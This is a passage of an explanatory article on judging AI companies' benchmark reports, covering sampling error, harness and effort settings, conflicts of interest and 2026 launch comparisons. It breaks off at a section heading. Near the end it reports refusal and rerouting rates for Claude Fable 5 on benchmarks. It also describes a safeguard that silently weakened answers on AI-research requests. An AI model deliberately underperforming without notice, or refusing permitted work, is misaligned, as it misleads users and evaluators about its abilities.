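# How to judge AI companies' evaluation reports and outside commentary on them

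## What evaluation reports contain and who comments on them

The developer of an AI model publishes the model's test results in an evaluation report. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and their main competitors issue one or more with each major release. Most of the figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Buyers choose products by these figures, and reporters use them to say which company is ahead. The company that sells the model normally also runs the tests, so the scores are self-reported. Other people then retell the results, dispute them or rerun the tests.

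### The documents

A launch post is the web page that announces a model, usually with a table comparing its scores with those of rivals. A model card is a short data sheet on a model's intended uses, test results and weaknesses. A system card is a long document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. A methodology note gives the settings used to produce the scores, and may be a separate page or a few lines of small print under a chart. In a risk report, the company makes a case about how dangerous its models are with the present safeguards, using test scores as evidence. Companies use these names loosely, so a document's title doesn't reliably indicate what it contains.

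Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany any trained model. One of their two examples was for a smile detector. Model cards have since grown much longer. In *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, Workroom Productions counts 6 pages of assessment in the card for Claude 3.5 (June 2024) and more than 200 in the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

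Longer reports are not necessarily complete. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations and found that essential details about what developers tested and under which conditions were often missing or scattered across several sources.

### One score from start to finish

In a hypothetical launch post, a model scores 85% on a coding benchmark of 500 tasks. That score depends on at least eight choices, each of which can change it even if the model stays the same.

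An evaluation starts with a choice of tasks, and a benchmark's tasks can change between versions. Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that a model carries out at a computer's command line, shrank from 74 tasks to 66 between versions 3.0 and 4.0, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* also lists 20 revised tasks. The maintainers explain that they removed saturated tasks, which strong models now solve routinely. A model that had solved 50 of the old 74 tasks, including all eight that were removed, would drop from 67.6% to 63.6% on the remaining 66. Readers need to know the version, the number of tasks and, if the developer ran only some of them, how it chose them.

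The harness is the software around the model during a test: prompts, tools, time limits and retry rules. It affects results enough that Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists them by pairs of model and agent tool. Engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, because under a strict memory limit a brief spike can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The benchmark's public leaderboard used a more lenient set-up. A report should therefore name the harness and its version, and state the tools, time limit and memory limit.

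Test results can also depend on how the tester reaches the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes choices that testers can make at every stage of a test. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch's analysts marked two of these choices as high-impact, the harness and the provider that serves the model. They also found that standard testing libraries use different prompts and temperatures for the same science questions. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words.

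Scores also depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation a model spends before it answers. On the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), OpenAI's Noam Brown complained that the usual grid of scores doesn't account for how long a model may think. If a developer runs its own model at the highest setting and quotes a rival's score at the default, the difference in scores is partly due to the settings. Testers cannot always state the effort used, because some agent tools adjust it during the test in ways that testers cannot correct. Testing at full effort is also getting slow. According to The Information, Brown predicted on a conference panel in July 2026 that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it.

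Readers also need to know how many attempts the model had at each task and whether the score is their average or their best. A score from one attempt per task is called pass@1, and keeping the best of several attempts produces a higher figure. Pass@1 also varies from run to run. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, using three models and two harnesses. The pass@1 score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate this variation.

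The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a note from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, shows that scoring rules can differ widely within a single index. On Terminal-Bench, the work either passes or fails an automatic test suite. On FrontierCode-AA, an answer gets zero if it fails a blocking check and otherwise between 70% and 100%, so a model that barely passed every blocking check would score 70% there but 100% under a pass/fail rule. Developers do not always give this much detail about scoring. When Dhar and colleagues filled in a standard form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, they had to enter "N.A" under the metric for six of eleven benchmarks.

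Some runs end in errors, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them. The errors that remain in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are mostly refusals by the model and answers that exceeded the output limit. In the invented example, the model solved 425 of 500 tasks, or 85.0%. If ten of the failures were refusals and the developer excludes them, the score becomes 425 of 490, or 86.7%. Either rule is defensible if the report gives the number of runs excluded and the reason.

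Averaging and rounding are the last steps in calculating a score. The Artificial Analysis index gives three benchmarks equal weight even though they have different numbers of tasks (132, 66 and 124), so one task in Terminal-Bench (66 tasks) counts twice as much as one in FrontierCode-AA (132 tasks). This weighting is fine, but readers need to know the weights to recalculate the total. If scores are rounded to whole numbers, 422 of 500 (84.4%) becomes 84% and 423 of 500 (84.6%) becomes 85%, so a one-task difference appears as a one-point lead.

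Despite this freedom, companies' scores on at least one benchmark are mostly not inflated. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions, on leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared the results with the developers' own. Most matched closely, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. This is weaker evidence about scores on long coding tasks, which depend on tools, memory and time limits in ways that multiple-choice scores do not.

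### How much of a score is chance

Full disclosure of all these choices would still leave luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions that its makers might have used. How far would the score wander if they drew again? For tasks with a right-or-wrong result, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

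where p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks. For 85% on 500 tasks this is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here 3.1 points, so it runs from 81.9% to 88.1%.

Suppose a rival solves 435 of the 500 and scores 87%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. A reader who has only the two totals combines the errors as √(1.6² + 1.5²) = 2.2 points. The interval for the rival's two-point lead then runs from 2.3 points behind to 6.3 points ahead, so the true difference could easily be zero.

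Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in a comparison, if the analyst also compares the results task by task. Wang (2025) explains why with an exam analogy in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. If both take the same exam, easier questions can't explain the difference. Similarly, tasks that both models solve or both fail cancel out in a task-by-task comparison, so only the tasks where their results differ add uncertainty.

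| What the reader knows about 85% against 87% | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two totals | 2.2 points | −2.3 to +6.3 |
| Same tasks, models disagree on 60 (35 to 25) | 1.5 points | −1.0 to +5.0 |
| Same tasks, models disagree on 20 (15 to 5) | 0.9 points | +0.3 to +3.7 |

The lead is two points in every row, but only the last row gives good reason to call it real. A reader needs task-by-task results to get beyond the first row, and launch posts rarely include them. Without them, a reader can use a rule of thumb from Wang, a researcher at Meta, who found across more than 100,000 pairs of models that the standard error of a paired lead was usually close to that of a single score. By that rule, a lead on 500 tasks at around 85% should exceed about three points before anyone relies on it. Leads in real releases are often smaller. In *The Evolution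 of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for students of model training, Lambert recalls that when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week in February 2026, the gaps in their headline scores were tiny and "settled nothing about which model to use".

Wang separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently on different tries, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over many attempts reduces prediction noise but not data noise. It can still be well worth doing, because prediction noise is typically larger. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five successive checkpoints raised one run's lead over the other from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. But an error bar based only on repeated runs omits data noise, and Wang faults the Terminal-Bench paper for using one.

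More questions help with both kinds of noise, but detecting small differences takes many of them. Under plausible assumptions, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference four times out of five. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 1.5-point difference takes nearly 3,900. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks, so with one attempt per task, a score of 85% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8.6 points either way.

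Published error bars can be too narrow. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. After accounting for such clusters, Miller found a standard error 1.9 times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. On DROP, a reading test, it was three times the uncorrected figure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the invented coding score, its standard error would be between 2.7 and 4.0 points instead of 1.6.

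### Hardt on rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the scores. Much of the evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s, which Hardt recounts in an earlier essay with the same title. The order of models on ImageNet, the leading test of the period, carried over to many other sets of pictures. It also stayed the same when researchers retrained the main model designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately messy dataset they built to match ImageNet only in size. Accuracy figures, by contrast, did not carry over even between similar datasets.

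Hardt does not think this holds for language models, at least not without extra work. If it did, a reader could ignore the 85% and still use the ranking. Developers now train on huge collections of web text, and outsiders don't know how much a model has practised the kind of task in the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this practice from contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. The practice is legitimate, but it still distorts comparisons because a weaker model may have had more of it.

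Zhang (2026), a doctoral student at the same institute, reports that across 61 language models and 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed about which model was better in roughly one pair of models out of four. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* proposes giving every model the same training for the task before testing it. This makes the rankings more consistent, but it compares the models' potential, whereas customers get the models as shipped. It also requires access for further training, which outsiders often lack.

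Hardt also finds problems with combined scores. Merging many tasks into one ranking is like holding an election, and every voting rule can produce odd results. For example, adding weak models to some popular combined benchmarks can change the order of the top models. Another problem is that models used as graders favour their own answers. Statistical corrections exist, but when the model being tested is at least as good as the model grading it, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

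*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) challenges the case for rankings by collecting findings that they are stable only among models with the same training data, and that results on an original test and a recreated one can be unrelated or even reversed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* frames the dispute in terms of two uses of a benchmark. A researcher who uses a benchmark as a compass needs only the direction of improvement to be right, while someone who uses it as a certificate also needs the level to be right. The 85% in a launch post serves as a certificate, the use that Hardt's evidence supports least.

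### Clear, checkable, reproduced, true

Readers tend to confuse four properties of a claim with one another. Suppose the launch post gives the invented score in full: 425 of 500 tasks, one attempt each, default reasoning effort, and the benchmark's own automatic tests as grader. That claim is clearly stated, but it may be false, because a bug in the developer's copy of the tests could have let broken code pass.

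The claim is checkable if an outsider can learn from the report what to inspect or run, and what result would contradict the claim. For this score, that means providing the harness, the exact model version and preferably the model's answers. Dhar and colleagues list "reproducibility" among the weak points of evaluation reports, by which they mean gaps in this kind of information. Even when a report provides all of it, outsiders may not check the claim.

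A result counts as reproduced only when someone other than the developer has run the test again and obtained the same score, within a margin. *What a benchmark score actually measures*, by LayerLens, a company with its own testing platform, describes two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026 that used the same harness and scored 70.6 and 72.8. Given the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, neither score disproves the other, and a developer who had published 72.8 would have no reason to retract it.

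A result can be reproducible even though the claim based on it is false. If the answers to the 500 tasks were in the training data, every outsider who reruns the test may get 85%, but the claim that the model can repair unfamiliar software will still be wrong. A rambling system card with undefined terms and a mislabelled chart may still rest on a careful experiment, and a company may be right about an internal model that outsiders aren't allowed to test. Having only the company's word is a reason to be less confident in such a claim, but not to call it false.

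### Who comments

Outside commentators differ in which of these properties they can judge, and their standing depends more on that than on their titles. Close readers compare the parts of the published document with one another. They can catch an undefined term or a contradiction, but usually cannot tell whether a score is right. Independent testers such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run the benchmarks themselves, which Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, considers harder than most people appreciate. Their pages still need careful reading because Epoch AI, for example, shows its own runs together with results from leaderboards and other primary sources. Reviewers with inside access, such as the research nonprofit METR, see material that the company withholds from the public, and their readers cannot check most of it. Reporters reach far more people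 and have to condense what they report. The subheading of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents Hardt as believing benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", while much of Hardt's own essay is about why they worked. Automated news sites also publish commentary. Four Signals' *The Model Scored 30%. The Harness Scored 100%* (2026) is a page about a post on the developer site dev.to, with a relevance score of 8 that, by the publisher's own account, comes from "a customisable AI persona". The persona rated the story for novelty, technical depth and usefulness to engineering managers, but not for accuracy.

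## Comparison tables for Muse Spark and GPT-6.2

The scores in one row of a comparison table often come from different testers, who may have used different harnesses, effort settings and numbers of attempts. Meta's tables for its Muse Spark models and OpenAI's claims for GPT-6.2 Astra, all from 2026, contain most of the mismatches a reader is likely to find elsewhere, though some of the companies' choices favoured competitors.

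### Meta's rules for its rivals

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and compared it with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and xAI's Grok 4.2. For each rival, the general rule in Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* was to report either the developer's published score or the score from Meta's own run, whichever was higher.

This rule favours the rivals, because the table uses the higher of two scores for each of them but Muse Spark has only one. If a rival's two runs differ only by chance, and each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the higher score will on average be 0.8 points above the model's true score. Outsiders can partly check whether the rule was followed by confirming that no rival's score in the table is lower than the one its developer had published.

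Meta followed a different rule for coding and agent tests, in which a model uses tools to complete a task. It used the developer's published score for a rival model and ran the rival itself only if there was none. Published scores probably favour the rivals too, because their developers could pick a harness that suited them, while Muse Spark had only a command line and a file tool for SWE-bench Verified. Muse Spark has the advantage when Meta runs the rival, because the rival has to work in Meta's harness. Meta admits that its tools and prompts may not suit other companies' models and that the results may understate what those models can do.

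Every model ran at its highest reasoning effort, which was "high" for Gemini, "xhigh" for GPT and "max" for Claude, but these settings don't use equal amounts of computation. *Life After Llama*, a news analysis of the launch, reports how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) three of the models used on ten benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis. Muse Spark used about 59 million, GPT-5.4 116 million and Claude Opus 4.6 158 million. If Meta's tests followed the same pattern, running every model at its highest setting helped the rivals' scores and hid Muse Spark's lower token use.

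According to the small print, Meta repaired three of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, as Google had done, because their faulty tests rejected even the official solution. This gives Muse Spark an advantage of at most 0.6 points over a rival whose developer left the faults in. On ScreenSpot Pro, a test of finding the right spot on a screenshot, Meta left out Grok's low score because it suspected that Grok used a different coordinate system, although printing the score would have been easier and made Muse Spark look better.

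Meta's testing rules changed between April and July. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) described running rivals "at high reasoning effort" in its general set-up, which covers the tests of risk and behaviour. If "high" is the name of a setting, it is below the top setting, which Meta had used for GPT and Claude in April. Meta also removed refusals and occasional errors before scoring, which tends to raise the scores of models that refuse often, though a higher score is not a better result in a test of dangerous abilities.

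### Humanity's Last Exam at 58% and 39.9%

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in hundreds of disciplines. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a score of 58% for contemplating mode, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. *Life After Llama* puts this next to the 39.9% that Artificial Analysis measured in thinking mode, where a single agent reasons before answering. Other published scores suggest that neither exaggeration nor the benefit of contemplating mode explains the 18-point gap.

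| Muse Spark configuration | Tools | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | Probably none | Artificial Analysis | 39.9% |
| Standard entry | Probably none | Meta | 42.8% |
| Standard entry | Yes | Meta | 50.4% |
| Contemplating mode | Yes | Meta | 58.4% |

The launch post doesn't mention tools next to the 58%, but the score tracker AI Stats lists it as 58.4% "with tools". In Meta's test, the tools were a command line and a web browser, with a few sites blocked because they might contain the answers. The 50.4% comes from Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, and the 42.8% from There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a list of self-reported scores. Muse Spark also scored 42.8% on a health benchmark, so the last figure may be a copying error.

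*Life After Llama* doesn't say whether Artificial Analysis allowed tools, but its other figures make it fairly clear that tools weren't allowed. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.7% and GPT-5.4 41.6%. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview tests, lists Gemini at 44.4% without tools and 51.4% with them, and GPT-5.4 at 39.8% and 52.1%. The independent scores are close to the scores without tools.

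On these figures, about 8 of the 18.5 points come from contemplating mode, 7.6 from tools and 2.9 from the change of tester. The split is rough, since tools and extra agents may help with some of the same questions. Tools added between 7 and 13 points for the three rivals on the notes page, so 7.6 is unremarkable. The last 2.9 points are harder to explain, but could come from a different question set, a different grader or luck. Meta used the full set of 2,500 questions, one attempt each, with OpenAI's o3-mini as grader. *Life After Llama* gives none of these details for Artificial Analysis. The difference deserves a second look because Artificial Analysis scored both Gemini and GPT-5.4 slightly above the figures on the notes page, but scored Muse Spark below Meta's figure.

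The fairest comparison for the 58.4% is with another company's most expensive mode, and Meta names Gemini Deep Think and GPT Pro as the competition in its launch post. AI Stats lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 58.7% with tools, so the two scores are practically equal.

### What repeated attempts add

In contemplating mode, agents propose solutions, refine them and combine them into one answer. Only that answer is graded, so the mode counts as one attempt per question even though the system makes several drafts. Meta doesn't say in its note how many drafts the system makes.

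Generating several drafts can raise a score a great deal. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each question in any one draft, and the drafts are independent. The probability that four drafts are all wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13, so the probability that at least one is right is about 0.87. If the system always picks a right answer when it has one, its score rises from 40% to about 87%, even though the underlying model is no better.

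Both conditions matter. A system that finds the right answer in three cases out of four when it is there would score 65%, and one that picks at random would still score 40%. Independence is also doubtful, because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge on the first try will usually lack it on the fourth. A score of 40% can arise in different ways, and they respond very differently to repetition:

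| How a model comes to score 40% on one try | Four tries, right answer always picked out |
|---|---|
| 40% chance on every question | 87% |
| 70% chance on half the questions, 10% on the other half | 67% |
| Certain success on 40% of the questions, certain failure on the rest | 40% |

Muse Spark's gain of about 8 points is small compared with the gain in the first row. Presumably, either its drafts tend to fail on the same questions or the system often fails to pick the correct draft.

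Meta's note also uses repeated attempts in two ways that are easy to confuse. On ZeroBench, a set of 100 hard questions about images, it reports pass@5, which counts a question as solved if any of five attempts is right, without requiring the model to pick the right one. A model with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly on a single attempt would score 92%. On SWE-bench Verified, Meta averaged 15 attempts at each task, which would leave that model's expected score at 40% and only reduce random variation. Pass@5 is therefore more generous, even though it uses fewer attempts. It follows ZeroBench's own leaderboard, and the comparison is fair as long as rival models also get five attempts.

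### The coding scores of September 2026

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. All four had scores on DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs: 75.4% for Muse Spark, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini and 67.4% for Fable 5.1. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) argued that these scores did not come from one controlled experiment, though anyone reading only the numbers might conclude that Meta now had the best coding model and that Anthropic was far behind.

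The companies differed in how much they disclosed. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) summarises Meta's methodology for version 1.3, which was fairly specific about DeepSWE. Meta ran its own model at maximum effort with a harness called mini-swe-agent and took its rivals' scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard, which uses the same harness. Meta gave no range of uncertainty, although the leaderboard does. Google also named Datacurve's leaderboard as the source of its rivals' scores. For OpenAI, Marie had to infer the source from the scores themselves. One row of OpenAI's table repeats four scores from Anthropic's table in the same order (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3) and then adds Google's figure for Gemini. Marie calls this strong evidence of copying, which seems right.

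Marie accepts copying published scores in principle. If the source is clear and the test conditions match, a copied score can be better than a new run by a competitor who doesn't know the model. But a company may spend weeks finding the best configuration for its own new model and then use whatever scores are available for the others.

Mismatched conditions could explain Fable 5.1's low score. Datacurve's leaderboard had Anthropic's older Opus 5 at 74%, well above the 67.4% that Anthropic's system card gives for Fable 5.1. A difference in set-up is a more likely explanation than a decline of that size. Other tests of software work put Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's combined score for such benchmarks was 167 for Fable 5.1 and 164 for GPT-6 Astra. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026),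 a test on companies' private code, Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8% and GPT-6 Astra came second, though the test had only ten tasks.

Meta's lead is small. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so the 1.3 points between Muse Spark and GPT-6 Astra amount to one or two tasks, well within sampling error. No whole number of tasks out of 113 gives 75.4% (85 gives 75.2% and 86 gives 76.1%), so the figure is presumably an average over several runs. If so, Meta could have published at least the spread between runs. Still, the lead isn't implausible, since Willison quotes Artificial Analysis as placing Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on its general index.

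Meta and Datacurve used the same harness, so a leaderboard score near 75% would be good evidence that Meta had measured properly. One reader's comment under Tenten's article therefore goes too far in claiming that a later listing would settle nothing because a company's own run and a leaderboard run are different measurements.

The disagreements on other benchmarks were larger. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Meta's figures were far higher than Anthropic's (50.3% against 26.9% for Opus 5, and 46.7% against 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol), so Meta was not simply marking its rivals down. Different scoring rules may explain part of the disagreement. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page gives two figures for OSWorld 2.0, and the choice between them changes which model ranks higher.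 Opus 5 leads Muse Spark by 68.3% to 66.9% with partial credit for unfinished tasks, but Muse Spark leads by 32.0% to 31.4% without it.

### Meta's stake in the exam's maker

Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cofounded Scale AI, the data company that created Humanity's Last Exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Wang. When Meta launched its first model under him, one of the two scores it chose for the announcement of contemplating mode was from Humanity's Last Exam. Wang also speaks for the models in public, and called version 1.3 "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

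This is a real conflict of interest. Meta gains if people regard the exam as important, and former Scale AI staff may know things about its questions that other developers don't. Before Wang arrived, critics had also accused Meta of training its previous model, Llama 4, on benchmark answers, which adds to the suspicion. But a developer could cheat on this exam without a contact at Scale AI, since enough material about it is online that Meta blocked several websites during its own test.

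Muse Spark does not do better on this exam than its general ability would suggest, as it should if inside knowledge had given it a large advantage. With tools, it scored 50.4%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro (51.4%), GPT-5.4 (52.1%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (53.1%). In the independent test, it trailed Gemini and GPT-5.4, which also beat it on the general index. These figures don't rule out a smaller advantage, and rerunning the same questions would not reveal one.

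Scale AI also publishes SWE-Atlas, a coding benchmark in Meta's September table. Muse Spark 1.3's lead there looks more suspicious, because it beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.9 points on SWE-Atlas's questions about codebases but by only 2.4 on DeepSWE, and the two tied on Terminal-Bench 2.1. However, Muse Spark had gained more since version 1.2 on DeepSWE, which comes from Datacurve, than on SWE-Atlas (20.4 points versus 13.2). If Meta had been exploiting its connection to Scale AI, the larger gain should have been on SWE-Atlas.

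OpenAI has such a tie too, because it created HealthBench. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark beat GPT-5.4 on the hard part of HealthBench by 42.8% to 40.1%. Companies with money and expert contacts build many of the good benchmarks, so excluding their tests would leave readers with less evidence. Stating the connection beside the score would take only a line, and a result that depends on one such test should count for less until a test without such a tie shows the same.

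### GPT-6.2 Astra at 5% of the cost

OpenAI's launch post of November 17, 2026, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promised better results from fewer output tokens. Its most striking comparison was on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra scored 5.5 points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. The test's authorship is not a problem, since BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* attributes it to Dawn Song's team at the University of California, Berkeley. The same article says the test has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 professions.

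Newsroom America doesn't give the two scores, but a reader can work them out. OpenAI also said the new model beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points, and Vellum lists GPT-6 Astra at 59.3. If the test's version and scoring stayed the same, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 64.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 59.0.

OpenAI added that Fable 5.2's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.2 Astra和Sol* (2026) explains that these were completed by a fallback model, which takes over from the model under test. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring Fable 5.2 itself, but a customer who pays for Fable 5.2 and gets the fallback model's answer would want them included.

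Excluding nine tasks from Fable 5.2's score probably doesn't explain Astra's 5.5-point lead, though neither news report says how many tasks the leaderboard comparison used. If it used 1,500 equally weighted tasks, counting all nine as perfect would raise Fable 5.2's score from 59.0 to 59.2, and counting them all as failures would lower it to 58.6. With only 150 tasks, the range would be 55.5 to 61.5, still below Astra's score. The nine tasks could erase the lead only if the comparison had about 67 tasks or fewer, and removing them from Astra's score instead gives the same limit. Publishing the number of tasks would settle the question.

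The 5% figure needs careful reading because the cost of a task depends on the price per token, the number of tokens and the effort setting, and the two news reports don't give the effort setting for either model. Raising a model's score by the last few points is often expensive. If Fable 5.2 had a cheaper setting that scored 57 at a quarter of the cost, Astra would lead that setting by 7.5 points at 20% of its cost, instead of 5%. The ratio also varies by test. On a set of legal assignments, OpenAI claimed more than double Fable 5.2's pass rate at about one-sixth (roughly 17%) of the cost.

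OpenAI also claims that GPT-6.2 Astra did the exam for less than a third of its predecessor's cost. Published prices allow a rough check of this claim. Ordinary input and output tokens became 20% cheaper, so at those prices the new model would also have to use at least 58% fewer tokens. But cached input, meaning text the model has already processed and reads again, became 60% cheaper. Agents reread a lot of text, so a smaller reduction in tokens could be enough.

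Independent results support OpenAI's claim that its models are cheaper, but they would not support a general claim that they are better. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models occupy most of the cost frontier, the models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task. It also confirms GPT-6.2 Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research work that OpenAI had cited. But it ranks Fable 5.2 first overall, and ahead of Astra in factual knowledge and physics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met Epoch's standard for its employees.

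### Is it fair to test each model at its best?

Companies can reply that testing models under different settings is often fairest. Models differ in how they use tools and memory, and customers will pick the configuration that works, so using the same harness for every model may lower a model's score because of a limitation that no customer would accept.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, support this argument. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post gave the 99.9% in its opening paragraph. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With the standard harness,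 the model apparently had to work out again things it had already understood. The standard harness also cost more to run, $26,098 against $18,817, according to R&D World. The higher score is the better guide to what GPT-6 Astra can do, but anyone comparing it with a rival should first find out whether the rival could keep its reasoning too.

The defence works if every model gets a comparable search for its best configuration, and if the table shows what that configuration costs. Meta's April rules partly met the first condition by accepting rivals' own scores, and OpenAI's figures for Agents' Last Exam partly met the second. Customers also need to be able to use the configuration. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% on DeepSWE at maximum effort, a setting Meta was still holding back for more safety testing when it published the score.

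## The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card and what outsiders could not reproduce

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. In the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company described Fable 5 as state-of-the-art on nearly every benchmark it had tested. Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) gives the detailed results. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest ones. Outsiders also could not test either model between June 12, when Anthropic suspended both to comply with US export controls, and July 1, when it restored access, according to a notice posted by Willison (2026).

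### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but classifiers screened each request. If a request touched on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or a few other subjects, the classifiers blocked it or passed it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Of the 26 rows in the card's summary table, 15 give a score for Mythos 5, which the public could not use, but not for Fable 5.

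Testing Fable 5 was a poor substitute because Opus 4.8 often wrote part of the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports how often this happened to several testers, and Anthropic published two figures of its own.

| Where | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | under 5% | Anthropic |
| Intelligence Index | about 8% | Artificial Analysis |
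| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% | Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% | the benchmark's evaluators |

Anthropic's 5% figure can be right even though the benchmark figures are all higher, because benchmarks contain far more hard science and security work than ordinary use does.

The testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The lower score represents 110 correct answers, so Opus 4.8 supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers behind the higher one. Because 93.18% is the joint score of two models, its closeness to the 94.1% Anthropic reports for Mythos 5 does not show that Vals AI reproduced that result.

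According to a passage of the system card that Willison (2026) quoted the day after the release, Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's answers without notice if a user asked for help building advanced language models. The company expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. For anyone testing the model on AI research, it would have been worse than a refusal, because they could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's real ability. Researchers protested, and by June 11 Anthropic had replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to Opus.

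### What Simula examined

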